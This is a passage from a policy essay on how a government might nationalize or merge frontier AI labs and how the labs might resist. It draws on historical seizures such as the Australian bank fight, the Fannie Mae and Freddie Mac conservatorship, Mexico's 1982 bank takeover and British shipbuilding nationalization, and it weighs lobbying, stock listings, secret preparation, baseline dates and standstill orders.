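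Mustchin is more skeptical about Aims of Industry, because state ownership kept growing during the decades when the group was most active. The group opposed the nationalization of the railways and advised doctors in their campaign against the National Health Service, and it lost both times. Sugar was probably easier to save because Labour had little to lose by dropping it. A defender of the company wrote to The Spectator that its only aim was to get sugar off the list, which it achieved.

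### The Australian banks

Australia's banks had less time to prepare. In August 1947, after a Saturday cabinet meeting, Prime Minister Ben Chifley announced in a 42-word statement that his Labor government would nationalize them (The New Daily, 2017). The plan covered eight private banks, worth £1 billion and employing 20,000 people. Labor had a majority in parliament, and the plan became law by Christmas, according to Banking Day's *Australia's banking nationalisation war re-examined*.

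The banks went to court before the government could carry out the takeover. On August 11, 1948, the High Court struck down the law, ruling that it would interfere with free trade between the states, which the constitution protects (Parliamentary Education Office, *Bank Nationalisation Case*). The government appealed to the Privy Council in London and lost again.

Meanwhile the banks encouraged their staff to campaign against nationalization in the evenings and at weekends, according to The Inverell Times article *Australia once voted to save the banks*. Chifley had promised that no bank officer would lose his job, but in September 1947 a staff spokesman replied that a country town would not need six branch managers, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. There were 2,700 private bank branches, so most towns had somebody with a personal reason to oppose nationalization.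 The Sydney banks also paid for front organizations so that they did not have to lead the opposition publicly, according to *The mobilisation of capital behind the battle for freedom*.

Crawshaw (2018) writes that the banks kept campaigning after they won in court and supported the opposition Liberals in the December 1949 election, which Labor lost. They had some reason to continue, since a minister had said a month before the vote that bank nationalization could not be a live issue at that election but was not dead either (Papers Past, *Australian Banking Control*, 1949).

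The banks spent millions of pounds, far more than Tate & Lyle is known to have spent. Even £5 million would have been only half a percent of what they stood to lose. It is uncertain how much the money contributed to Labor's defeat. The New Daily finds the defeat hard to explain without the banks, but also blames the government for defending its plan feebly. Honest History's *Ben Chifley’s botched attempt to nationalise Australia’s banks* (2017) also cites petrol rationing and other leftover wartime controls. *Bank Nationalisation Bill*, published by the Robert Menzies Institute, gives the issue a major role, though the institute is named after the winner of the election.

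The court case mattered most, because it kept the banks private until voters could remove the government. An American lab facing a takeover law in early 2027 would have to delay the takeover for about two years, until a new president took office.

### What the AI companies have done

The AI companies' political activity in 2025 and 2026 looks similar, but most of it was about regulation. The largest effort was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to elect candidates from either party who favored light national rules over differing state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger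 safeguards. The two groups opposed each other, and neither was set up to stop a takeover.

Despite this spending, AI arguably helped bring about the "data-center-skeptic" Democratic victory in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The result was bad for the industry, but it is weak evidence of whether the super PAC was effective, because the PAC backed candidates in both parties. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic told investors it expects to keep supporting political groups.

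The labs have also hired or appointed former officials. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Dean Ball worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 before joining OpenAI. Former officials know whom to call and which objections the government will take seriously, which would help a lab facing a forced merger. But companies in every regulated industry hire such people, so the appointments do not show that the labs expect a forced merger.

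Anthropic's lawsuits concern a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow uses of its AI such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued to remove the label. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

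Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The company has more to lose from the label's effect on private customers, who might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Courts would probably give a lab less help against a takeover than they gave the Australian banks. A lab could challenge a president who seized it without Congress's consent, and Redwood's reading of the precedents suggests it would win. If Congress authorized the takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation but would not otherwise limit what the government could take, as Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* The lab would then mostly be arguing about the price.

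### OpenAI's offer

Only OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake clearly responded to talk of public ownership. The company wanted to defuse political pressure in Washington, according to reporting quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion.

The Sanders bill would have taken half the company, or $426 billion. Giving up a tenth of that sum as insurance makes financial sense only if it lowers the bill's chance of passing by roughly ten percentage points, and the bill probably never had a 10 percent chance.

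OpenAI may have had other reasons for making the offer. For example, the conflict of interest that Senator King warned about could make officials reluctant to regulate the company. The offer might also have helped OpenAI deal with milder measures that were much more likely to be adopted than the Sanders bill. Altman suggested that every leading lab give up 5 percent, which would have kept OpenAI from falling behind its competitors.

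A concession can also invite further demands. Techdirt describes the 5 percent stake as a cut Trump was demanding in return for not attacking the companies. If that is right, conceding once would show him that the method works. A stake also gives officials a legal position inside the company that they could use to ask for more, unless the terms rule that out.

### Whether a stock-market listing protects a lab

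If millions of voters own a company through their pension funds, a government that seized it for less than it was worth would be taking money from those voters. Anthropic's November listing made it the first frontier lab to test whether this deters a seizure. It had an obvious commercial reason to list, which was to pay for computing power, and nothing in the coverage suggests it listed to prevent a takeover.

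The public owns very little of Anthropic so far. The offering sold about 7 percent of its shares, at $83 each, judging from the figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) estimates that index funds, which hold much of Americans' retirement savings, may buy up to 30 percent of those shares by the end of the year. That would give them about 2 percent of the company, so few savers would notice the loss if it were nationalized.

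Anthropic's larger owners would make more useful allies. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both know how to lobby. The founders and other large holders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, so they could not sell those shares if a takeover bill appeared in the spring. Employees also own shares, but Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees, far fewer than the 20,000 Australian bank staff and much less evenly spread across the country.

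How hard any of these owners would fight depends on the compensation. An index fund that received the full market price could reinvest the money in other shares and would have no financial reason to object. A public listing therefore protects a lab best against a government that plans to pay less than the market price.

Porcaro suggests that the government might be able to seize control of Anthropic for far less than its target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He starts with a case that involves no discount, in which the government takes all of a company's 100 million shares at their market price of $2, for a total of $200 million. Officials can start from the market price, although shareholders could sue for more. As the formula for a threatened firm showed, a threat lowers that price before the state pays anything.

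Anthropic's voting structure may give a government a cheaper option. One special share gives the founders a majority of the votes, and another lets the trust elect four of the seven directors. A government that wanted control rather than profits might try to take those two shares and leave the public's alone. Nobody has tested whether American law would permit this or what the two shares would be worth. The special votes might also lapse when the shares changed hands, as they do at many companies with a similar structure.

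Investors in Anthropic's IPO did not seem very worried about a seizure. Porcaro thinks the prospectus may leave the risk out, although Nolan discusses the company's political risks under a heading that includes "possible nationalization". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports general nervousness about a Democratic crackdown on AI. Yet WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. With a private placement, Anthropic raised more than $107 billion.

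In jhallard's scenario, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon escalates until investors stop funding the lab. The real dispute was still in court when investors put a record sum into Anthropic's listing, which is some evidence against the scenario. But the government had not forced the company to retrain a model, as it does in the scenario, so the listing shows only that investors will tolerate a milder conflict.

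### The argument against state control

Companies resisting a takeover need an argument that appeals to people who own no shares. Adam Thierer offers one in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people learn which ideas work when many companies try different ones in a market. A government that owned the labs would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he thinks officials have no good way of knowing. He also fears that government control would harm free speech and national competitiveness. He says broad taxes or general regulations would address concerns about wealth or safety without public ownership.

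Thierer's argument works well against the Sanders bill's main purpose, because a tax can share AI profits with the public without a government commission voting on how labs are run. It works less well against a merger meant to slow AI down. Someone who thinks the labs are discovering dangerous abilities too quickly will not be reassured that competition helps them discover more. General regulation might still be the better answer, but Thierer would have to show that it could restrain a race between labs, not just praise the race.

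Thierer also treats small stakes and full ownership as versions of the same mistake. But a nonvoting 5 percent stake would not put officials in charge of research, so his objection applies to it only if it leads to a larger stake or gives the government a reason to favor the companies it partly owns.

Public opinion gives the labs some room to resist, though not much. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people can want rules without wanting public ownership, and Thierer could claim many of them for his side. The November exit poll is no clearer on ownership, because a voter can worry about a nearby data center without having a view on who should own OpenAI.

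### When resistance backfires

Fighting in public may persuade people that a company has too much power. In July 1949 a Labour MP complained in Parliament about political propaganda on rationed sugar (Hansard, 1949). Two years later another asked what the government would do about companies that spent tax-free money on politics (Hansard, 1951). Australia's Labor movement already distrusted the banks as a "money power", and a campaign costing millions is unlikely to have reduced that distrust.

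Neither campaign backfired badly enough to bring about a takeover. But people remember Mr Cube and the Australian banks partly because they won, and Aims of Industry's failed campaigns are much less famous. Tate & Lyle and the banks also had advantages that the labs lack, since Tate & Lyle sold a household staple and the banks had staff in most towns whom local people knew. A lab that spends $100 million on elections while warning that its own technology could cause a catastrophe may find it harder to present itself as a victim.

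The Pentagon dispute is the closest the AI industry has come to a test of political resistance. Anthropic refused a demand, and the government responded with a ban and a damaging label, which the district court considered retaliation. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Officials did not take over the company, and losing government customers made it less useful to the Pentagon, which may have made owning it less appealing.

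If labs expected open opposition to provoke a stronger response, they could let trade groups and investors speak for them, as the Sydney banks did with their front organizations. That would be safer until someone traced the funding to the labs, when a lab's secret campaign against public control would become a better argument for a takeover than anything it had said openly.

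## Preparing a takeover in secret and carrying it out fast

A lab can race, lobby or move its weights only if it suspects a takeover is coming. A government could therefore prepare the takeover in secret and finish it before the lab's managers had time to react. The United States in 2008 and Mexico in 1982 took over some of their largest financial companies with almost no warning to the companies' managers. France, by contrast, publicly debated nationalization for nine months, which gave Paribas time to act.

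### The weekend of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were shareholder-owned companies that Congress had chartered to support the mortgage market. By 2006 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of home loans, almost half the national total. When house prices fell, they lost billions, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson feared their collapse would bring down the financial system.

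The Treasury asked for its legal powers in public. Until then, no law had clearly set out what to do if either company became insolvent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency*. On July 13, 2008, Paulson proposed letting the Treasury invest in the companies and giving a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), more power over them. He told senators that if people knew the government had a bazooka, it might never need to take it out. Both chief executives praised the plan, and it became law on July 30.

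The preparation after that was secret. *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* (Jester, Kabaker and colleagues, 2018), written by former Treasury officials and advisers, describes it. Examiners from the banking agencies spent August studying the companies' mortgages, and the investment bank Morgan Stanley did its own review. The Federal Reserve's examiners estimated that losses could reach $60 billion to $70 billion, which suggested that both companies were already insolvent. The Treasury ruled out long negotiations because they "almost certainly would leak". According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, Federal Reserve staff were working at Fannie, but its chief executive, Daniel Mudd, later said he had not known the Federal Reserve was involved.

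On August 25 the Treasury team discovered that FHFA had just told both companies in writing that they had enough capital. Only FHFA could take over the companies, and to do so it needed evidence that they were badly short of capital or unsafely run. The bank examiners had to use their own data to convince FHFA's staff. Paulson needed three weeks to persuade the agency, and the takeover followed within days.

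| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, September 4 | Paulson discusses the seizure with President Bush. FHFA sends both companies scathing reviews. |
| Friday afternoon | Officials tell the executives that the government will take control, with or without their consent. |
| Friday evening | The *Wall Street Journal* reports the plan after the stock market closes. |
| Saturday | The takeover takes effect with both boards' agreement. |
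| Sunday, 11 a.m. | FHFA releases its announcement. New chief executives replace the old ones. |
| Monday | Both companies open for business, and their shares fall below $1. |

Paulson recalls in *On the Brink* that he promised Bush the first sound the executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac heard would be "their heads hitting the floor". According to Mortgage Daily, he wanted to act before the companies could mobilize their allies in Congress. He had up to $100 billion ready for each company and replacements for both chief executives. The boards could still have refused. FHFA's director, James Lockhart, wanted their consent to avoid "nasty lawsuits", so officials built a case that left the boards little choice.

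Investors were less surprised than the managers. Financial Advisor's *How Paulson Gave Hedge Funds Advance Word of Fannie Mae Rescue* reports that Paulson had told a group of fund managers about the idea seven weeks earlier, and that one of them called his lawyer, who told him to stop trading the shares. Fannie's shares fell from $14.13 on the day of that meeting to about $7 at the close on the Friday of the takeover. Most of the sellers presumably had no inside information but could see that the company was in trouble.

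### Mexico closes its banks

President José López Portillo announced the nationalization of Mexico's private banks in his annual address on September 1, 1982, accusing them of helping a group of Mexicans rob the country. Maxfield's *The International Political Economy of Bank Nationalization* reports that the president cried and one banker fainted. López Portillo also imposed exchange controls and closed the banks until the following Monday, which gave the government several days to take charge before anyone could withdraw money over the counter.

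NZPA-Reuter's *Mexican Govt takes over nation's banks* reports that the bankers reacted with disbelief. Customers lined up at cash machines, and many employers said they could not pay that week's wages. The government sent officials to France, Britain, West Germany and Switzerland to explain the takeover. *Mexican businessmen denounce take-overs* reports that when the banks reopened there were long lines but no early sign of panic.

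The surprise left the banks' owners no time to sell. It did little to protect the money the president most wanted to keep in Mexico, because so much had already left that the country was virtually bankrupt. In the weeks before the speech, Mexico had run out of money to repay its foreign debts, devalued the peso and introduced some exchange controls, so people with savings had good reason to expect worse. A government would have the same problem if it seized a lab that had already copied its weights abroad, since it would gain the offices and data centers but not sole control of the model.

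### Nine banks in one afternoon

A government that wants a stake rather than control can move even faster. On October 13, 2008, a few weeks after the Fannie and Freddie takeover, the Treasury called the heads of nine large American banks to a 3 p.m. meeting. They were already in Washington for International Monetary Fund meetings, according to American Banker's *Treasury Calls Meeting of Big Banks*. Paulson wanted them to sell preferred shares to the government as part of a $250 billion program based on a rescue law Congress had just passed.

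Officials expected to argue for several hours, but the meeting took about one, a reporter told WVIA (2008). All nine banks had signed by 6:30 that evening. Paulson's talking points help explain the quick agreement, since they included a warning to any bank that did not like the idea that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance" (Walsh, 2009, *Bush Administration Threatened Banks To Accept State Aid*). The official *Joint statement* (2008), issued the next morning, called the program voluntary.

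This is probably the closest model for a sudden government stake in the AI labs. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump told TIME he "might" do so, and the September accord had already brought the heads of several AI companies to the White House. He was discussing the precedent of Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the shares and got no board seat. But no regulator has the everyday power over the labs that bank supervisors had over the nine banks, so a similar threat would put less pressure on them.

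### Whether a lab takeover could be as quick

Paulson's team could use a recent law written for the two companies it wanted to take over, but no similar law exists for AI labs. As Redwood pointed out, the Defense Production Act's seizure powers have expired, and Lawfare notes that Congress designed the act's main powers for steel mills and tank factories. Even smaller steps have an uncertain legal basis. When senators asked a Pentagon official which law allowed the department to take equity stakes in companies, he promised a legal justification but would not say when it would arrive, Lawfare reports.

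The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* goes too far in saying that the United States has no legal authority to halt a dangerous frontier model, since the June 2026 export order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline within hours. But taking over the lab itself would probably require Congress to act.

A request to Congress would give the labs notice. Swagel (2009), who worked at the Treasury during the financial crisis, recalls that legislation was possible only once officials could say that the crisis was imminent. Fannie and Freddie had nearly eight weeks between Paulson's proposal and the takeover, but they could do little with the time because their business consisted of mortgages and guarantees and depended on a charter from Congress.

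A lab could do much more with the same warning. About 40 hours passed between the Friday evening leak and the Sunday announcement, which is enough time to send a large model abroad 80 times if each transfer takes half an hour, as in the earlier example. Moussa, by contrast, needed months to arrange the sale of one Swiss bank. Officials taking over a lab would therefore have to cut off outside access to the weights before they spoke to its managers, whereas Paulson could safely start with a meeting.

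To cut off access, a government needs people who know where the weights are, and they work for the lab or for the cloud companies that run its models. Amazon and Google are also large shareholders in Anthropic, and Google has a frontier lab of its own, so a government planning to merge all the labs would be asking one target for help with another. The labs also employ former officials who still have friends in government. Several agencies, a bank and a law firm worked on the 2008 plan without the executives finding out, but none of those advisers owned a large part of the companies.

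Suppose each person who knows the plan has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then 18 percent with 20 people and 87 percent with 200. A government could limit how many people know by telling the cloud companies only at the last minute, through an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The Commerce Department issued that order without a review by other agencies, which suggests a small group can prepare a freeze, though running the lab afterward would take many more people.

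Finding new managers would be harder too. Herbert Allison, who took over Fannie Mae, had chaired a large investment company, and there were other experienced financiers to choose from. Most of the people best able to run a frontier lab already work at one, and a government that wanted secrecy could not approach them. If the government chose badly, the researchers could leave.

Compensating shareholders would also be far more expensive than it was in 2008. The government paid shareholders of Fannie and Freddie almost nothing because the companies were failing and needed its money. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion when it began trading, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Their combined value is about 17 times the $200 billion that the Treasury first committed to Fannie and Freddie. The government could take control first and argue about compensation later, but no administration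 has that much money available without Congress. A takeover of labs that had run out of investors, as Schneier and Sanders propose, would be much closer to the 2008 case.

Even with all this in place, officials probably could not merge the labs in a weekend. When they took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, they chose conservatorship, in which the government takes control but the company continues to operate. They rejected receivership, which would have meant deciding within days which of the companies' contracts to keep. A similar takeover of AI labs would put each one under new management and leave the merger for later. Anthropic's computing contracts alone would take a long time to sort out, and staff could resign in the meantime.

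### What surprise costs

A small group working in secret has to concentrate on the takeover and may have little idea what comes next. Jester and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the conservatorship to prevent a disaster, not to reform the companies. They expected Congress to settle the companies' future, but both were still in conservatorship when Thompson (2021) wrote *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, more than twelve years later. The public did well financially, since by 2018 the companies had paid over $285 billion in dividends on an investment of $191 billion. A merged AI lab would need a plan much sooner, because its models would soon be out of date.

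The takeover also frightened investors in other companies. It wiped out most of the value of Fannie and Freddie's existing shares, including preferred shares that many banks held, and the losses contributed to several bank failures. Kevin Warsh, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, told the inquiry that investors panicked and reassessed everything they owned. Paulson had hoped for calm and later called himself naive. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed about a week after the takeover, but it had serious problems of its own, so it is hard to say how much the takeover contributed.

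Officials had also spent weeks saying that the two companies were sound. HousingWire asked how much of what officials said anyone could now believe. If a government seized one AI lab after denying that it planned to, the other labs would ignore its denials and could copy their weights the same day. The government would therefore have to seize every lab at once, which would mean telling more people beforehand and make a leak more likely.

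A sudden takeover is also open to challenge because nobody has had a chance to argue about it first. Business leaders in Monterrey, Mexico's conservative industrial center, denounced the bank nationalization within days. CEEY's *Nacionalización bancaria. Tomo II* (2018), a collection of participants' recollections, includes testimony from the judge who heard a constitutional case about the nationalization. In it, the banker Carlos Abedrop Dávila writes that people still speculate widely about the president's motive. Fannie and Freddie's boards consented to their takeover, which reduced the legal risk, although shareholders later challenged a change to the terms. The board of a healthy lab would have much less reason to consent, and Anthropic has already shown that it is willing to sue.

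### When everyone already expects a takeover

Even if the government kept the date of a takeover secret, labs would still know that one was possible. Trump and Sanders have both talked publicly about the government owning part of the labs, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for full nationalization days before the November election. In the earlier formula for a threatened firm, a yearly chance of seizure lowered the firm's value even though nobody knew the date.

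Hiding the date could even make a lab act sooner. Suppose it could spend $1 billion building up a foreign subsidiary that would save its owners $10 billion in a seizure. If the lab knew the seizure was three years away, it could put off the expense, but if it faced a 25 percent chance each year and expected no warning, it would have reason to start now. At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, waiting makes sense only if the yearly chance is below about 1 percent. Copying the weights costs far less than $1 billion, so an even smaller chance could justify it if the lab would accept the legal risk.

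Surprise works better against steps that make sense only at the last moment, such as publishing the lab's best model, because the lab can't time them without knowing the date of the takeover. But the lab could beforehand give a copy of the model to someone abroad, who would publish it after a seizure.

Managers may also fail to prepare for a danger that others can see. In March 2008 a White House economist circulated an analysis that called a government seizure of Fannie Mae "inevitable", yet the seizure six months later surprised the company's chief business officer. Some AI executives may be just as complacent, particularly if officials keep reassuring them. But a government that relied on this would need every lab to be unprepared, since a single lab with a copy of its weights abroad could spoil the plan. An open freeze on the weights would give up surprise, but it would not depend on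 managers being unprepared.

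## Cut-off dates and freezes that remove the reward for acting early

On July 31, 1974, Britain's Labour government announced that it would nationalize the shipbuilding industry. It did not take over the companies until July 1, 1977, so their owners had almost three years to pay themselves the companies' cash, sell the shipyards or push up profits. The government could safely announce its plan so early because it had made most of these moves pointless or costly. It based compensation on the companies' value before the announcement, and it said that rules protecting their assets would apply from the day of the announcement, although Parliament had not yet passed them.

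A government that planned to merge AI labs could copy both devices. It could set a baseline date and use a company's assets or performance on that date to determine the company's share or compensation. It could also issue a standstill order forbidding the company to move, sell, publish or destroy listed assets while the government prepares its measure.

### What a baseline date does to the race

In the earlier contest, four equal labs each spent $18.75 billion trying to become the surviving company, because winning was worth $100 billion more than losing. Suppose that only a fraction *w* of that gap depends on how the labs perform from now on, and that their standing on a past date settles the rest. No lab can change its past standing, so each one competes only for *w*(*W* − *L*), and its spending falls to

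*x* = *w*(*W* − *L*)(*n* − 1)/*n*²

| Share of the gap that depends on current performance (*w*) | Spending per lab | Total for four labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.75 billion | $75 billion |
| 0.5 | $9.4 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 0.2 | $3.75 billion | $15 billion |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

Fishing regulators have long faced this problem because they often divide quotas according to past catches. Bergland, Clark and Pedersen (2001) use a two-country model in *Rent-Seeking and Quota Regulation of a Renewable Resource* to show that dividing quotas this way can give each country a reason to overfish before the quotas begin.

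American clam boat owners did something similar. *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), by the economist Sylvia Brandt, studies the surf clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast, where regulators and boat owners negotiated tradable quotas from 1985 to 1989. Owners expected each boat's quota to depend on its catch history, so they sent idle boats back to sea, and the median number of active boats rose from 119 to 138. Once the quotas were in place and owners could trade them separately from the boats, the median fell to 56.

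Brandt compared surf clams with the ocean quahog, a similar clam for which hardly anyone expected quotas. During the negotiations, productivity fell by 5.5 percent in the surf clam fishery and 1.2 percent in the quahog fishery. That difference is small compared with normal year-to-year variation, so the returning boats are better evidence than the productivity figures. A lab trying to improve its record might similarly start a training run it did not need, or sell its services at a loss to gain customers.

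Brandt recommends announcing, preferably before negotiations begin, a date after which catches will not count. American regulators call this a control date. A notice in the Federal Register (2013) set a control date of March 1, 2013 for boats that trawl for bottom-dwelling fish in the western Gulf of Alaska. The regional fishery council had decided only in February to develop a quota system, so owners had little chance to build up their catches before the date. The council expected most of that year's fishing to be over by March 1, and the notice appeared on March 21, so owners also had little chance to fish for long after the date without knowing about it.

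A baseline date for AI labs would also have to fall before they had reason to expect one. Trump and Sanders both backed some public ownership in June 2026, so a date in May 2026 would be much harder to exploit than one in 2027.

### Whether the labs would believe the date

Under the Alaska notice, later catches "may not be credited", but the council could still choose a different date or none. Regulators do change these dates. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* notice gave November 5, 1999 as the date for one part of the Pacific coast groundfish fishery. That council later announced a new date for the same part, September 13, 2006, while still considering whether to limit access. An owner who ignored the first date and started fishing in 2003 would have started before the second.

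Doubts of this kind quickly weaken a baseline date. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and the labs see a 25 percent chance that the government will drop the old date and judge them only on current performance. The expected share of the gap that depends on current performance is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25, or 0.4. Each lab spends $7.5 billion, twice what it would spend if it trusted the date.

American farmers have faced the same uncertainty. Some of their subsidies depended on how much land they had planted in the past, and a 2002 law let them update those figures. Bhaskar and Beghin (2010), in *Decoupled Farm Payments and the Role of Base Acreage and Yield Updating*, calculate that a farmer who is certain of a future update should plant 6.25 percent more land than one who rules it out. The effect is modest and comes from a model of a single crop, but a lab hoping to lead the merged company would have far more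 at stake.

Britain's date lasted longer than the Pacific one. The government announced in March 1975 that it would use average share prices from September 1973 to February 1974, ending on the day of the election that brought it to power. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), the terms stayed in place through two failed bills. The Conservatives, who took office in 1979, called the terms "grossly unfair" to some companies but kept them because many people had already sold shares based on them.

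A government could make a baseline date more credible by publishing the full terms early and letting investors trade on them. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so changing the terms later would hurt investors who had relied on them. The commitment would be weaker for OpenAI, which isn't publicly listed.

### What a fixed date gets wrong

The British compensation terms took no account of the companies' later performance. British Aircraft Corporation, which the government took over in April 1977, had increased its pre-tax profits from £13.7 million in 1973 to £39.9 million in 1976. Its owners valued it at no less than £275 million at the takeover but received £95 million, about 35 percent of that. The owners of the shipbuilder Vosper Thornycroft received £5.3 million for a business they valued at £37.7 million.

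These are the owners' own valuations, and high inflation accounts for part of the growth in profits. But the companies kept growing when their owners could expect little reward for it, perhaps because nobody knew whether the bill would pass. This is mildly reassuring evidence that labs would keep doing useful work, but they might also ignore the baseline and keep racing in case the merger never happened.

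Even when the valuation date is fixed, the two sides can still disagree about the value. Most of the British companies had no stock-market price, so negotiators had to estimate what investors would have paid. In late 1978 the government offered about £51 million for British Aircraft Corporation, while the owners' representative insisted that even a minimal valuation for the baseline period would be £175 million. They did not agree until August 1980, more than three years after the takeover. Negotiators would have to estimate the value of OpenAI's shares in a similar way, and officials choosing a lead lab would also have to decide which tests of capability or security to count.

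The European Court of Human Rights accepted the early valuation period in 1986, partly because officials could reasonably expect the prospect of nationalization to distort later prices. American courts may be less willing to accept an early date, because they normally measure just compensation by market value on the day of the taking. Congress might have more freedom to use a past date in choosing a lead lab or dividing extra shares in the merged company.

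An old baseline may also favor the wrong lab, since a ranking of models from May 2026 might be a poor guide to which lab should lead in 2028. It could also reward past recklessness. The Alaska council wanted quotas partly because boats that tried to avoid catching prohibited species could lose fish to boats that did not. If it then divided the quotas by past catch, the careless boats would start with larger shares. A capability baseline would similarly favor labs that had rushed before anyone proposed a merger.

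Basing the remaining fraction *w* on security would at least give labs a reason to keep doing useful work after the baseline date.

A baseline date can reduce what owners lose by releasing a model. In the earlier $100 billion example, a lab that published its weights just before the takeover put up to $40 billion of compensation at risk. If the state had already fixed the compensation according to the lab's past value, the owners would lose none of it by publishing. They could also move assets abroad and still receive full payment for them. A baseline date therefore needs a rule that deducts such losses from the compensation or an order that forbids the actions that cause them.

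### How a standstill order works

Britain's 1977 nationalization law covered unusual payments and transactions made after the valuation period ended in February 1974. If a company had paid its shareholders too much, the state could subtract the excess from their compensation or, for later payments, recover it from the directors personally. It could also reclaim property transferred without permission. Ministers could approve exceptions, and they promised not to penalize reasonable business decisions made in good faith.

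British Aircraft Corporation's owners lost £19.7 million of compensation under these rules, mainly because of a £15 million special dividend in February 1974. The corporation was not on the list of companies to nationalize, but the state took it in place of a listed subsidiary because the corporation owned works that had once belonged to that subsidiary. Vosper tried to keep its ship-repair operations by reorganizing its business two days before the act came into force, but failed.

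Tax authorities also use rules that apply from the day of announcement. In 2016 the American drug company Pfizer was planning a $160 billion merger with Allergan that would have moved Pfizer's legal home to Ireland. On April 4 the US Treasury issued a rule that removed much of the tax benefit from any such deal completed on or after that day. The companies abandoned the merger two days later. A federal court in Texas ruled that the Treasury should have asked for public comments first, but the ruling came in September 2017, too late to save the merger.

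Courts can freeze assets before they decide who owns them, but this is less dependable. Kazakhstan took over BTA Bank in 2009, and its former chairman, Mukhtar Ablyazov, went to London. The bank accused him of embezzling billions of dollars, which he denied. The High Court froze his assets worldwide and ordered him to list them. In 2012 a judge found that he had hidden assets and lied about them, and sentenced him to 22 months in prison for contempt, but he fled abroad. A dispute over whether the freeze covered money he had borrowed went to the UK Supreme Court.

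A rule alone was enough to stop Pfizer, because it needed the tax authorities to accept its new legal home. Ablyazov, by contrast, only needed to hide his assets. A lab's weights are easier to hide than a merger, so an order against a lab could not rely on the lab's own list of copies.

### What an order for a lab would have to cover

| What the order forbids | Exceptions the lab would need | How inspectors could check |
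|---|---|---|
| Transfers of weights, code or control of subsidiaries | Copies to approved data centers | An independent inventory of copies, and records of large outgoing transfers |
| Publication of weights | Models the lab has already published | Locks that need an outside custodian's approval to open |
| Large training runs | Safety research and small experiments | Cloud companies' usage records and data centers' electricity use |
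| Deletion of weights, code or records | Routine removal of temporary files | A sealed copy outside the lab's control |

Publishing model weights calls for the strictest controls because no court can undo millions of downloads. Britain could cancel the transfer of a shipyard because the yard stayed where it was. Deducting the loss caused by publication from the owners' compensation would deter only those who cared mainly about money.

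Training runs are hard to define. A limit on chips or electricity would miss improvements in the software that trains models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that technical teams in a government project should report each time they increase "effective compute" by a set amount. This measure includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. When she wrote in September 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after a doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Inspectors enforcing a freeze would need a single threshold, and employees who reported a hidden run would need protection.

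The legal basis for a training freeze is also uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of computing power so tightly that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Congress could copy Britain by announcing a freeze and passing the law later. It can often apply taxes and other financial rules to past conduct, but the Constitution forbids it to punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time. A lab that published its weights between the announcement and the law might lose compensation, but nobody could be imprisoned for the release unless it broke an existing rule, such as an export order.

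A training freeze would also have to be short because, by the earlier estimate, the best foreign models could catch up with the best American ones in about seven months if American training stopped. The British safeguards lasted for years. Researchers could also still resign, which no order could prevent.

### The order of the steps

A government could announce its measures in stages, starting with controls that also have an ordinary security purpose. It would first restrict exports of model weights and the sale of labs to foreign owners. It would then improve security and send inspectors to record where the weights were, and open merger talks only after that.

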